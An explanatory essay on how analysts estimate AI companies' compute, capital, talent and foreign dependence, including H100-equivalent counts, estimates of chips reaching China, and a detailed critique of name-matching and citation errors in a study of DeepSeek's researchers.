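# Estimating the talent, compute, capital and foreign dependence of AI companies

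## What an AI company's resources are and how they are measured

An AI company's resources are the people, computing capacity and money it uses to build and run AI models. Companies publish little about any of these, so governments, analysts and rivals estimate them from outside. They usually also estimate how much the company relies on other countries for research, chips and cloud services. The research institute Epoch AI maintains several of the public datasets used for this work. It explained in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that it built one of them because public data on the world's AI hardware can be fragmented and incomplete.

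Forecasters use such estimates to judge what a company could build next, since a larger model requires more chips, more money and people who know how to use both. Governments need them to find out whether export controls, legal limits on selling advanced chips to certain countries, are having any effect. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a newsletter article that tries to count every AI chip available to China, argues that without a credible number, any judgment of the controls is guesswork. Readers can also use the estimates to compare a company's claims with its resources, as analysts did when the Chinese developer DeepSeek announced a very low training cost for one of its models.

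Talent means the researchers and engineers who design, train and operate a company's models. Measuring it involves counting them and assessing where they learned the work and how good they are at it. Compute is computing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres. Companies use it to train models and to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. Capital is the money a company can spend, whether it comes from customers, investors, lenders, a parent company or a government. Foreign dependence can involve any of these resources. A company with plenty of staff, chips and cash may still rely on a foreign chip designer or on models that a foreign laboratory gives away. Measuring dependence means estimating what the company would lose if that supply stopped.

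### Stocks, flows and control

Talent, compute and capital each have a stock and a flow. The stock is what a company has on a given day, such as its staff, working chips or cash. The flow is what it gains or uses up over a period. The two can grow at different rates. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, by Emberson, reports that the world's stock of AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Juniewicz and You, reports that the new capacity chip companies sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. These figures are compatible because a stock that starts small can grow faster than the sales that feed it, and because they cover different periods.

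A run rate can also mislead, because it expresses revenue or spending at one moment as a yearly amount. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the revenue run rate of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If the rise was steady, Anthropic's actual revenue for those three months was between $2.25 billion and $7.5 billion.

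Anyone estimating compute also has to separate the chips a company owns from those it rents and those it uses for its own AI work. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so a ranking by chips owned puts them close to zero. Yet Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI could use the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Google owned roughly five million on the same measure, but it rents many of them to cloud customers and needs others for search and advertising, and its laboratory Google DeepMind probably uses slightly under half. xAI, which owned most of its chips, agreed in 2026 to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, so the data centre is still xAI's asset but now adds to Anthropic's capacity.

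Chips are not in use as soon as they are sold. Epoch AI estimates that cumulative sales by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. OpenAI's share of the world's compute is therefore 8.5% of everything sold, 11% of what was running assuming a one-quarter delay, or 14% assuming a two-quarter delay.

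### H100-equivalents and what they miss

Adding up unlike chips takes a common unit. Most published estimates use the H100-equivalent (H100e), which takes its name from the chip that dominated Nvidia's AI sales in 2023 and 2024:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)

Google's TPUv7 chip can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so in Epoch AI's example, one million TPUv7s equal 2.3 million H100e.

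H100e is a poor measure of Nvidia's H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China after US rules capped arithmetic power and sold there until April 2025. ChinaTalk puts the total at 1,495,352 chips, which convert to only 223,658 H100e, or 0.15 each. But the H20 has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably stronger than the H100 for inference. A language model has to read its parameters out of memory to produce each new piece of text, and the arithmetic units often stand idle while they wait. When that happens, faster memory helps much more than faster arithmetic. For a company that mainly serves users, 1.5 million H20s may therefore be as useful as 1.5 million H100s, nearly seven times the H100e count.

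The H200 is a milder case, counting the same as the H100 in H100e. The American think tank IFP explains that the two chips have the same logic die, the part that does the arithmetic, but the H200 has more advanced memory, in six stacks rather than five, and does better at inference.

To try to close the gap, Epoch AI estimates the total memory bandwidth that chip companies ship. In November 2026 it added an index that Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, built from operations per second, memory and communication between chips. Estimates of growth depend on the measure used. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. H100e remains the usual unit, but it suits training better than inference. It also assumes that chips perform as their manufacturers specify.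 ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips always do. If they fall short, 100,000 H100e of Huawei chips would do less work than 100,000 H100s.

### Intervals and simulation

Since almost every input is uncertain, a careful estimate is given as a range. A 90% interval is a range that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value, usually with a 5% chance that the value is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher. Estimators often get these intervals from a Monte Carlo simulation. They choose a range of plausible values for each input, and a computer then picks a random value from each range, calculates the result and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle result is the headline figure, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the interval.

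For the H20, Epoch AI cites analysts who put Nvidia's 2024 revenue from the chip at a little over $12 billion, and assumes a price between $10,000 and $15,000. With revenue fixed at $12 billion, each random price gives a count between 800,000 and 1.2 million chips, and thousands of draws show which counts in that range are likely. ChinaTalk used 200,000 draws, with many more inputs, to estimate the compute that smugglers brought into China in 2025. The median was 312,000 H100e, and the 90% interval ran from 176,000 to 565,000. Before news broke of an alleged scheme by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, the same simulation had a median of 240,000. That one case raised the median by 30%, which shows how much such an interval depends on its inputs.

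Adding up the low ends and the high ends of several estimates also usually gives too wide a range for their total. ChinaTalk combines legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad into a total of about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The ends of that range are very close to the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends, which would be correct only if all four estimates erred in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and a rough calculation gives a range of about 2.2 to 4 million.

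Epoch AI warns that the uncertainty intervals for two companies' Nvidia chip counts can overlap even when one company clearly has more, because both intervals include the same uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold in total.

### How far to trust each kind of evidence

An assessor can draw on audited filings, company statements, physical traces, press reports from unnamed sources and rivals' claims, roughly from most to least reliable.

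Listed companies must publish accounts, auditors check the annual ones, and false figures can bring lawsuits and fines. ChinaTalk is most confident about legal chip imports because the sellers are public companies. Epoch AI is least confident in its estimates for Amazon's Trainium chips and most confident in those for Nvidia's, because Nvidia's reported revenue roughly agrees with its own shipment figures. But managers want to show investors growth, so they may book revenue as early as the rules allow. They also withhold details that would help competitors or customers. Nvidia reports its AI computing revenue every quarter but does not consistently split it by chip, so estimators have to assume a product mix and a price.

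AI companies know what resources they have but choose how much to disclose. They have reason to overstate their resources when they are courting investors, customers or recruits, and to understate them when they want to look efficient or hold chips they should not have. A figure can also mislead because of the unit being counted. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of six million Blackwell GPUs, the company's newest generation. He was counting dies, and each chip contains two, so the figure was equivalent to three million chips. Epoch AI's estimate, based on a revenue model, is 2.54 million chips, about 15% fewer.

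Data centres, power lines and customs records are harder to fake, but the people who file the paperwork can still have reasons to mislead. A developer may apply for more electricity than it needs in order to reserve it, and a buyer evading export controls will try to leave no trace. Incomplete coverage is a bigger weakness, and it means that physical evidence can help set a lower bound on an estimate but is little help in setting an upper one. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025, because public reporting is so uneven.

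Press reports citing unnamed sources often contain the only figure available, such as the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025. The source may be an investor who wants a higher valuation, a supplier who wants talk of shortages, or an employee who wants to embarrass management by making the company's resources look small, and readers usually cannot tell which. They can check such a figure by estimating the same quantity another way. Epoch AI used plausible rental prices to convert the $16 billion into an amount of compute, and the result was broadly similar to the estimate it had derived from the electrical capacity OpenAI disclosed.

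A rival's claims about a company rank last as evidence, because the rival may belittle the company to investors and exaggerate its strength when seeking help from a government. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about 74% of OpenAI's 1.9. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was just over 40% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI finds that second ratio surprisingly low, but the two could be consistent if Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year, since the memo's figures are for year-end capacity and the bills cover the whole year.

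### An early template

Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, collected this kind of evidence for 26 large models that Chinese developers released between 2020 and 2022. For each model, they looked for the developers' affiliations, the funding, the training compute and the hardware, as well as the model's size, data, benchmark results and access rules. They also interviewed researchers at leading Chinese laboratories. Affiliations are a weak proxy for talent, but the template provides some evidence on all four resources, and anyone can repeat it using public documents.

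Huawei's team stopped training its 200-billion-parameter model PanGu-α after 40 billion tokens (short pieces of text), and Alibaba cut the training of its model PLUG from a planned 120 days to 35. Ding and Xiao saw both as signs of scarce compute. They also questioned English-language coverage that described WuDao 2.0, released by the state-sponsored Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, as the largest language model ever trained. WuDao 2.0 was a series of separate models, and no paper clearly described the one with 1.75 trillion parameters.

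On foreign dependence, Ding and Xiao reported that only 3 of the 26 models came with an explicit statement that their developers had used no Nvidia chips. The other 23 may not all have used them, because the study's table names no chip maker for 7 of them. The table lists Nvidia chips for 16 models and only Chinese hardware for the remaining 3, so from the table alone, the share that used Nvidia is between 62% and 88%. Alibaba had planned to train one of the 7, PLUG, on Nvidia's A100. One of the 16, Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, ran on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but Baidu's researchers emphasised the Huawei chips, which was better advertising in China.

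The compute figures need checking before reuse. For ERNIE 3.0 Titan, the table lists 4.2 × 10²² FLOP (arithmetic operations), but the text has 3,634 petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for 86,400 seconds, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the text's figure is 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, more than seven times the table's.

These findings cover 2020 to 2022. Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's A100 until October 2022, and 22 of the 26 models came out before then. By ChinaTalk's count, China has acquired about 1.25 million of Huawei's newer Ascend 910B and 910C chips since early 2024, so the same analysis of today's models could show a quite different level of dependence on Nvidia.

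## Tracing where a team's researchers studied and worked

Ding and Xiao recorded which organisations a model's developers belonged to, which reveals little about where those people trained. A fuller method is to take the names on a company's technical reports and trace each person's career through the affiliations listed on their published papers. The results can influence a country's policy on visas and research ties, because they indicate what share of a foreign company's researchers trained at that country's universities.

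The best-known example is *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), written for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. It traced the researchers named on DeepSeek's first five papers and concluded that more than half had never left China to study or work. Zegart and Johnston repeated the exercise with two more papers in June 2026. The method is easy to copy, but every step involves a choice, and some of those choices can change the result.

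### Deciding who is on the team

Companies seldom publish staff lists, so assessors usually collect author lists from technical reports. Zegart and Johnston collected 223 names from DeepSeek's first five papers, published between January 2024 and January 2025. The author list in the paper on DeepSeek's R1 model differed by nine names from the list on the website hosting the paper, so they included everyone on either list.

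An author list may include people who have since left. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026), the report on DeepSeek's V4 model lists nearly 300 research and engineering authors and marks 10 of them as departed. A list can also omit existing staff. DeepSeek's first paper named 53 staff in business, compliance, data annotation and design but did not list them as authors, and 40 of them became authors of later papers. Part of the apparent growth of DeepSeek's team therefore comes from a change in which staff are listed as authors.

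The assessor then has to decide which authors count. Zegart and Johnston kept them all. The DeepSeek V3 report lists 197 authors, of whom 148 worked in research and engineering, 30 in data annotation and 17 in business and compliance, while two combined research and engineering with one of the other roles. By the company's own labels, nearly a quarter of the authors did no research or engineering. They belong in a count of everyone who contributed to the model, but not in an estimate of research talent. The assessor can check how much the definition matters by calculating the result for the whole list, for researchers and engineers only, and for a core group such as the 31 people who signed all five papers. The assessor should choose the main definition before looking at anyone's career, to avoid picking the one that gives the most striking answer.

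### From names to careers

The next step is to match each name to a profile in a bibliographic database. Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications run by a non-profit. Each profile lists the papers that OpenAlex's software attributes to one person and the institutions printed on those papers. Zegart and Johnston found profiles for 211 of the 223 authors, and 201 of those profiles included at least one institution.

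To reconstruct a researcher's career, the assessor sorts the institutions by year, replaces each with its country and drops consecutive repeats. Someone who published from Tsinghua University until 2017, from Stanford in 2018 and from Peking University after that has the sequence China → United States → China. The assessor then groups the sequences by type to show the direction of movement. Of the 201 DeepSeek authors, 111 had only Chinese institutions on record, and 49 had a US institution somewhere in the sequence. Nineteen of those 49 started in China, went abroad and returned; 11 started in the United States and ended in China; 7 moved from China to the United States and stayed; 6 went back and forth more than once; and the rest took other routes.

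These sequences record where people published, which is only a rough guide to where they lived. Someone who took a master's degree in California and published nothing there will appear never to have left China. The claim in Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025) that more than half "never left China for schooling or work" is therefore stronger than the records support. The 2026 update refers more carefully to "recorded careers".

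This method can also overcount US ties, since a single paper with an American address is enough to create one. For 31 of the 49 people with US ties, the tie lasted one year. Some of them were probably visiting students, but others may have had a nominal joint appointment or a wrongly recorded address. A stricter rule would count a tie to a country only if at least two papers or a CV support it.

### Bounds for the missing authors

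Zegart and Johnston's headline share, 55%, is 111 divided by the 201 authors with known affiliations. The other 22 authors are missing from it. Assuming first that none of the missing authors had a China-only career, and then that all of them did, gives the lowest and highest possible shares:

lowest share = China-only authors ÷ all authors

highest share = (China-only authors + unknown authors) ÷ all authors

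For 2025, the range is about 50% (111 ÷ 223) to 60% (133 ÷ 223). The Hoover Institution's 2026 update reports 356 authors, of whom 271 had known affiliations, 145 had only Chinese ones and 80 had US ties. The same calculation gives a much wider range, from about 41% (145 ÷ 356) to 65% (230 ÷ 356), because the affiliations of 85 authors are unknown.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All authors | 223 | 356 |
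| Authors with unknown affiliations | 22 (10%) | 85 (24%) |
| China-only, share of known authors | 55% | 54% |
| China-only, possible share of all authors | 50–60% | 41–65% |
| US ties, share of known authors | 24% | 30% |
| US ties, possible share of all authors | 22–32% | 22–46% |

The reported share of researchers with China-only careers barely changed between the two studies, but the evidence for it became weaker. The pool grew by 133 people, while the number with known affiliations grew by only 70. In 2025, researchers with China-only careers would have been a majority of the whole team if just one of the 22 people without known affiliations had such a career. In 2026, 34 of the 85 people without known affiliations, or 40%, would need to have one.

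Publication counts give some idea of where in the range the true figure lies. In 2025, ten of the missing authors had a profile but no institution, and they averaged 4.4 publications each. Zegart and Johnston took them for junior staff and judged that leaving them out made little difference, which the 2025 bounds largely support. Recent graduates of Chinese universities may well be China-only more often than their senior colleagues, which would put the true 2026 figure in the upper half of the range. But someone hired straight from a foreign master's course would also have few papers, so this gives reason to expect a China-only majority but doesn't prove one.

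### Splitting and merging

The bounds allow for missing authors but hold only if the known careers are correct. That depends on name disambiguation, which means working out which of several people with the same or similar names wrote each paper. According to OpenAlex's *Disambiguation*, its software compares names, co-authors, institutions, research topics and citation patterns. It also uses ORCID, an identity number researchers can register for, but many papers lack one. OpenAlex acknowledges that it can split one person's papers across several profiles or merge several people's papers into one.

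Merging two people's records can only add institutions to a career, so it makes researchers look more international than they are and lowers the China-only share. Splitting one person's record removes institutions and raises that share. Splitting is a particular risk in studies of migration, because a researcher who moves from Beijing to Boston changes institution and often changes co-authors and topic too, which leaves the software less evidence for linking the earlier papers to the later ones.

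Merging affects Chinese names most because different characters, and different tones of the same syllable, end up with the same spelling in the Latin alphabet. The surnames 解 and 谢 both become Xie. A few surnames are also extremely common, and many authors publish under initials. Harzing (2026), in *The myth of the academic superstar*, examined a ranking of highly cited scientists by the data company Clarivate, which groups authors by surname and initials. Of its 100 most productive "academics", 92 had names of Chinese origin, and one "Y Wang" was credited with 40 articles a day. Different people can be merged even when full names are used. In an earlier study, Harzing found a single "Yang Wang" at Fudan University with posts in mechanical engineering, neurosurgery and urology, among others.

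OpenAlex does much more than Clarivate's ranking to tell people apart, so Harzing's figures don't indicate its error rate. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, took 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe, used AI agents to work out which papers each had written, and compared the results with OpenAlex. Of the Chinese scholars, 87 (9.7%) had more than one OpenAlex profile and 72 (8%) had none. Of the Americans, 54 (6%) had more than one and 108 (12%) had none. If DeepSeek's authors had multiple profiles as often as these Chinese scholars, about 19 of the 201 would have them, and part of their careers could be missing.

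Zhao and Chen give no single rate for merging in OpenAlex, but they report that precision, the share of a profile's papers that really belong to the person, was "not high" in any of the three regions. They cite a "Zhang Zhiguo" whose profile combined three unrelated sets of institutions. In Clarivate's separate system of author identifiers, they counted 40 identifiers that covered more than one person in the Chinese sample, 5 in the American and 171 in the European. The European figure seems to conflict with the idea that merging affects Chinese names most, and Zhao and Chen do not explain it. Their sample consisted of corresponding authors in leading journals. The software has less information for identifying young engineers who mostly publish conference papers and technical reports.

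A much larger test suggests that errors are common. *Evaluating authorship disambiguation quality through anomaly analysis on researchers' career transition* (Zhou and Sun, 2024) examined 5.8 million biomedical authors in OpenAlex. About 62% were listed last on a paper in the first year of their recorded careers, although that position usually goes to the head of the laboratory. One likely cause is splitting, since a senior scientist's later papers can end up in a separate profile. The rate was above 80% for authors without a recorded affiliation, and about 40% for those with an ORCID number, compared with 70% for those without. These figures are not error rates, because some people do publish as last author in their first year.

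The software can attach the wrong institution even when it identifies the right person. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* puts precision above 98% for most academic institutions but warns of worse results for companies and small institutes with short names. In one case, the software linked a company called Optical Sciences to papers from the University of Arizona's Optical Sciences Center.

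### Signs of merging in the DeepSeek study

Zegart and Johnston list 65 US institutions connected with DeepSeek's authors. Seven are hospitals or medical organisations, including Boston Children's Hospital and the MD Anderson Cancer Center, and three are the drug companies Pfizer, Amgen and Otsuka. An AI researcher may have worked on medical images, so a hospital affiliation is not surprising by itself, but ten medical and drug institutions are a lot for a company that builds language models.

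Other entries look like mistakes by the software that reads addresses. The list of institutions includes ORCID, which issues identity numbers to researchers, and Creative Commons, which writes copyright licences. Both names often appear in the small print of papers. The list also includes Capital University in Ohio, which may have been confused with Capital Medical University or Capital Normal University, both in Beijing. Settling these cases would require checking the original papers.

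The study also places 15 DeepSeek authors at US institutions in 2025 and describes four who appear never to have studied or worked in China. Some of the 15 may have left DeepSeek, and OpenAlex may not have recorded DeepSeek as an employer. But a profile with no trace of China is more likely to belong to someone else with the same name.

Staff outside research are another likely source of false matches. The V3 report lists 47 people who worked only in annotation, business or compliance, but only 22 people in the whole study had no known affiliation. The study must therefore have assigned an institutional history to at least 25 of the 47. Some of them may have published papers at university, but for anyone who had not, the history must have come from someone else's papers or a misread address.

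Biographies provide a stronger test. Zhenda Xie is one of the 31 people who signed all five papers. Zegart and Johnston report that he spent eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Optica, a society for optics research. His homepage, *Zhenda Xie 解振达*, instead lists a first degree from the University of Science and Technology of China in 2018, a doctorate from Tsinghua in 2023, and an internship at Microsoft Research Asia in between. The American career fits another Zhenda Xie, a physicist. *Harnessing high-dimensional hyperentanglement through a biphoton frequency comb* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2015) lists the physicist at UCLA and Columbia University three years before DeepSeek's Xie finished his first degree.

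Profiles on Rankless, a website that displays OpenAlex data, may help explain the error. The profile titled *Zhenda Xie* describes the physicist and lists 133 papers, most of them on optics. A separate profile from 2026 lists 10 of the DeepSeek researcher's papers, on computer vision and language models. If both profiles existed when Zegart and Johnston collected their data in February 2025, they picked the wrong one. That would be a third kind of error, made by the person doing the matching. If only one profile existed then, OpenAlex had merged the two men's records. Other databases also mix up researchers. For example, dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a paper on optical signals sent from a drone among Xie's papers on computer vision.

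Zegart and Johnston are probably also wrong to name Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, as someone who moved between China and the United States several times. Liang took both his degrees at Zhejiang University and built his career in Chinese finance before founding DeepSeek. Another researcher named Wenfeng Liang studies how tiny amounts of fluid move. According to AMiner, a Chinese database of researchers, he took a doctorate in Shenyang in 2014 and then taught at a university there. Duke University's *Wenfeng Liang* is a profile of the same man on an American laboratory's website. Rankless' *Wenfeng Liang*, which uses OpenAlex data, also shows work on fluids and electronic materials, with collaborators in the United States. Mistaking a profile like that for the founder's would explain his supposed travels.

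Minghua Zhang is a third doubtful case. Zegart and Johnston credit a DeepSeek author of that name with more than a decade at the State University of New York and Stony Brook University. Stony Brook University's *Minghua Zhang* describes a climate scientist who arrived there in 1988 and became dean of its school of marine and atmospheric sciences. He is very unlikely to have also worked on DeepSeek's models, but only the DeepSeek author's CV could rule it out.

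### Which findings survive

Correcting these three cases barely changes the overall result. If Xie and Liang count as China-only and Zhang as unknown, the China-only share rises from 111 of 201 to 113 of 200, and the number of people with US ties falls from 49 to 46. False matches to people with American careers make DeepSeek look less home-grown than it is. If half of the 49 US ties were false and those researchers had stayed in China, the China-only share would be about 67%. Splitting and unpublished foreign degrees make DeepSeek look more home-grown than it is, and nobody has measured the size of either effect for DeepSeek.

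The conclusion that DeepSeek drew mainly on people trained in China is therefore well supported, as is the narrower claim that over half of its authors with known affiliations have only Chinese ones on record. It is close to certain that the same is true of over half the whole team in 2025, if the matches are right, and likely but unproven in 2026.

The findings about people with American experience are much weaker, because the group is small and false matches are concentrated in it. Zegart and Johnston counted nine authors who had spent five years or more in the United States and described them as unusually accomplished. Of the three they named, two are Xie and Minghua Zhang, and the third is "B. Zhang", a very common surname with a single initial. They also named three of the six people said to have moved back and forth, including Liang and Minghua Zhang. No conclusion about either group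 is reliable until someone has checked every member by hand. The broader finding that most people with US ties returned to China is plausible, since they were writing papers for a Chinese company, but the percentages are unreliable.

In the 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, Zegart and Johnston write that their earlier findings hold and that most have sharpened. Their summary does not mention name matching. They report that 70.3% of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China, and that the length of a stay in the United States did not predict whether someone returned. The second finding rests partly on 13 long-stay authors, so a few false matches could change it.

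The core team's figures also suggest that the matching was unstable. In 2025, 28 of its 31 members had known affiliations, and 14 of those had only Chinese ones. In 2026, the core team was the 31 people who had signed all seven papers, and only 10 of them had purely Chinese careers. Anyone who signed all seven also signed the first five, so if the two studies counted authors in the same way, these are the same 31 people. At least four of them would then have gained a foreign affiliation in little more than a year, while still writing papers for DeepSeek. Some may have, but most of the change probably came from profiles that were corrected or newly mistaken.

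### A checking routine

An assessor can catch most of these problems in a few days of work on a team of this size.

1. Save the author list with each person's role, the OpenAlex profile chosen and the date. Profiles change as OpenAlex corrects them, and in July 2023 it replaced every author's identifier.

2. Flag suspicious profiles. Warning signs include a main field far from computing, hospital or drug-company addresses, a name with only initials, and papers from before the person could have graduated. A profile that contains none of the company's own papers or regular co-authors also needs checking.

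3. Check by hand every flagged profile, every member of the core team and anyone the report will mention by name. Good sources are homepages, CVs, theses and laboratory staff pages. Searching for the name in Chinese characters separates many people whose names look identical in the Latin alphabet.

4. Check a random sample of the remaining profiles to estimate the error rate. If 5 of 50 are wrong, the rate is 10%, with a 90% interval of roughly 4% to 20%. Finding no errors in 50 would still leave a rate of up to about 6% plausible.

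5. Where a conclusion depends on one institution, open the paper and read the printed address. OpenAlex gives the same advice to analysts who screen researchers for links to organisations of concern, and its records include the original text of each address.

6. Publish the unknown share and the bounds next to the headline, along with the error rate from the sample. For DeepSeek in 2025, that would mean reporting that 111 of 223 authors had only Chinese affiliations on record, 90 had at least one elsewhere and 22 were unknown, so that the China-only share was between 50% and 60% before any allowance for false matches.

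## Judging how strong a research team is

Where researchers trained is a weak guide to how good they are, so assessors often look at citations, which are references to a researcher's papers in other people's work. A researcher's citation count is the total across all their publications. Their h-index is the largest number h such that they have h papers with at least h citations each. Their i10-index is the number of their papers with at least ten citations.

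Suppose one researcher has five papers with 900, 40, 12, 4 and 1 citations. The total is 957 and the i10-index is 3. The h-index is 4, because four papers have at least four citations each but fewer than five have at least five. A second researcher has ten papers with 12 citations each, for a total of 120 citations, an h-index of 10 and an i10-index of 10. The first researcher has about eight times as many citations as the second but less than half the h-index.

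The first researcher's total depends almost entirely on one paper, and would be the same whether they had the central idea or were the last of 200 co-authors. The two indices limit the effect of a single hit, which is a drawback in AI, where one paper can matter more than a career of modest ones. They also can't exceed the number of papers a person has published, so a new PhD graduate with three excellent papers has an h-index of at most 3. All three measures tend to favour older researchers, and none counts work that stays inside a company.

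### DeepSeek's authors against OpenAI's

Zegart and Johnston used these measures to challenge the view that DeepSeek had succeeded with inexperienced staff. They compared DeepSeek's authors with the 265 people listed on the system card (a safety document) for OpenAI's o1 model.

| | DeepSeek, all authors | DeepSeek, core team | OpenAI o1, all authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 211 | 31 | 265 |
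| Mean citations | 1,059 | 1,554 | 4,403 |
| Median citations | 249 | 501 | 338 |
| Median h-index | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| Median i10-index | 5 | 11 | 4 |
| Median number of papers | 24 | 51 | 16 |

They concluded that many of DeepSeek's central contributors were better published and more consistently cited, but they compared DeepSeek's core team with everyone on OpenAI's list. A core team will usually look better than a full list, and every member of DeepSeek's has at least five papers by definition. Across the two full lists, OpenAI's median citation count is 36% higher and its mean is more than four times DeepSeek's, while DeepSeek has a narrow lead on the median h-index and i10-index. A fair test would compare DeepSeek's core team with an equivalent group from OpenAI, such as people who signed several of its reports.

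The Decoder's *US think tank warns of "reverse brain drain" in China's AI sector* made the mismatch worse by comparing the core team's mean of 1,554 citations with OpenAI's median of 338, which makes DeepSeek look 4.6 times stronger. The mean for OpenAI's full list is 2.8 times the mean for DeepSeek's core team.

Zegart and Johnston also argue that experience is more evenly spread at DeepSeek than at OpenAI, because DeepSeek's mean is about four times its median and OpenAI's is 13 times. The figures support that, but an uneven team is not necessarily weaker, since hiring one famous researcher would widen the gap between mean and median without making anyone else worse.

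Merged profiles probably inflate some of these numbers. A median of 51 papers is surprisingly high for the core of a company with a reputation for hiring young researchers. Merging could also help explain why the Hoover Institution update found that authors with US ties were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations, since a merged profile combines different people's citations and countries.

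### Citations that follow success

DeepSeek's median citation count rose from 249 in the 2025 study to 681 in the 2026 update. The Hoover Institution attributes this partly to how quickly other researchers took up DeepSeek's 2025 work. Every author of a technical report gets credit for all its citations, so an engineer with 100 citations who was one of 200 authors on a report that gained 600 would now have 700, but may be no better an engineer than before. Using the new median to explain why DeepSeek's models did well would be partly circular, because the models' success helped raise the median.

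The two medians also describe different groups, because the 2026 pool is larger and has a stricter inclusion rule. For the core team, the update gives the earlier median as roughly 700, but the 2025 study gives 501, so the rise to 1,200 is either about 70% or about 140%.

To predict how good a model will be, an assessor should count only citations made before work on the model began and leave out the company's own reports. Even the 2025 median does not meet these criteria, because it includes citations to papers DeepSeek published in 2024.

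### Researchers who stop publishing

Secrecy causes the opposite error, because publication records underrate researchers at companies that publish little. A strong researcher who joins such a company almost stops publishing new papers, while an equally good one at an open company continues. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers. Its researchers' records will therefore grow more slowly than before, even if their work is just as good.

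A similar mismatch appears between countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts China ahead in AI publications and citations, but it counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China. It also finds that the most capable models are now the least transparent. Secrecy probably explains only part of the mismatch, since American companies also have more chips.

An assessor should treat a closed company's unpublished research as unknown, not as zero. It is better to compare what each company's researchers published before they were hired, though this leaves out people who had published nothing when they joined.

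### Core contributors and departures

Author lists are often more useful for identifying the most important researchers than for scoring them. Besides the core team of 31, 50 of DeepSeek's authors signed four of its first five papers, 64 signed three, 55 signed two and 22 signed only one. DeepSeek labelled 4 of the 39 authors on its Coder-V2 paper, and 18 of the 194 on its R1 paper, as core contributors. Zegart and Johnston write that all four from Coder-V2 were among the 18 and signed every paper, but a table in their study lists only one of the four as a core contributor to R1, so it is safer to take these labels from the original papers.

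Someone who has worked on every model probably knows how the whole system fits together, and would be harder to replace than someone who worked on one. But a recurring author may no longer work at the company. In its author list, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) marks core team members Bingxuan Wang, Chong Ruan and Daya Guo as having left. *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* (Wan 万, 2026), a Chinese article on star researchers leaving large companies, reports that Fuli Luo, also a core member, went to Xiaomi. So at least 4 of the 31 had left by August 2026, although the Hoover Institution's update describes the core team as steady in size.

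The ten people marked on the V4 list as having left are a minimum, because anyone who left before work on V4 began would not appear on it. Comparing the lists in successive reports gives a better record of departures. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described keeping the team stable as perhaps the company's biggest risk.

Reported pay offers some evidence of what rivals think a researcher is worth. According to Wan, Xiaomi hired Luo for about 10 million yuan a year, and Guo's package at ByteDance was rumoured to be nearly 100 million. Such figures are hard to verify, may include shares received over several years, and depend on how badly the employer needs someone. They are also a poor basis for ranking teams. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that Anthropic's chief executive was unwilling to match Meta's offers, yet Anthropic had kept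 more of its recruits than Meta had.

### Retention at the main laboratories

A company's retention rate is the share of people hired in a given period who still work there after a fixed time. The best-known figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers across the technology industry. For people hired between 2021 and early 2023, the two-year retention rate was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

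An assessor can turn these into yearly losses:

yearly loss = 1 − √(two-year retention rate)

That gives about 11% for Anthropic, 12% for DeepMind, 18% for OpenAI and 20% for Meta. For comparison, SignalFire (2026) puts engineer attrition at large technology companies at about 9%, but that figure includes long-serving staff, who usually leave less often than recent recruits.

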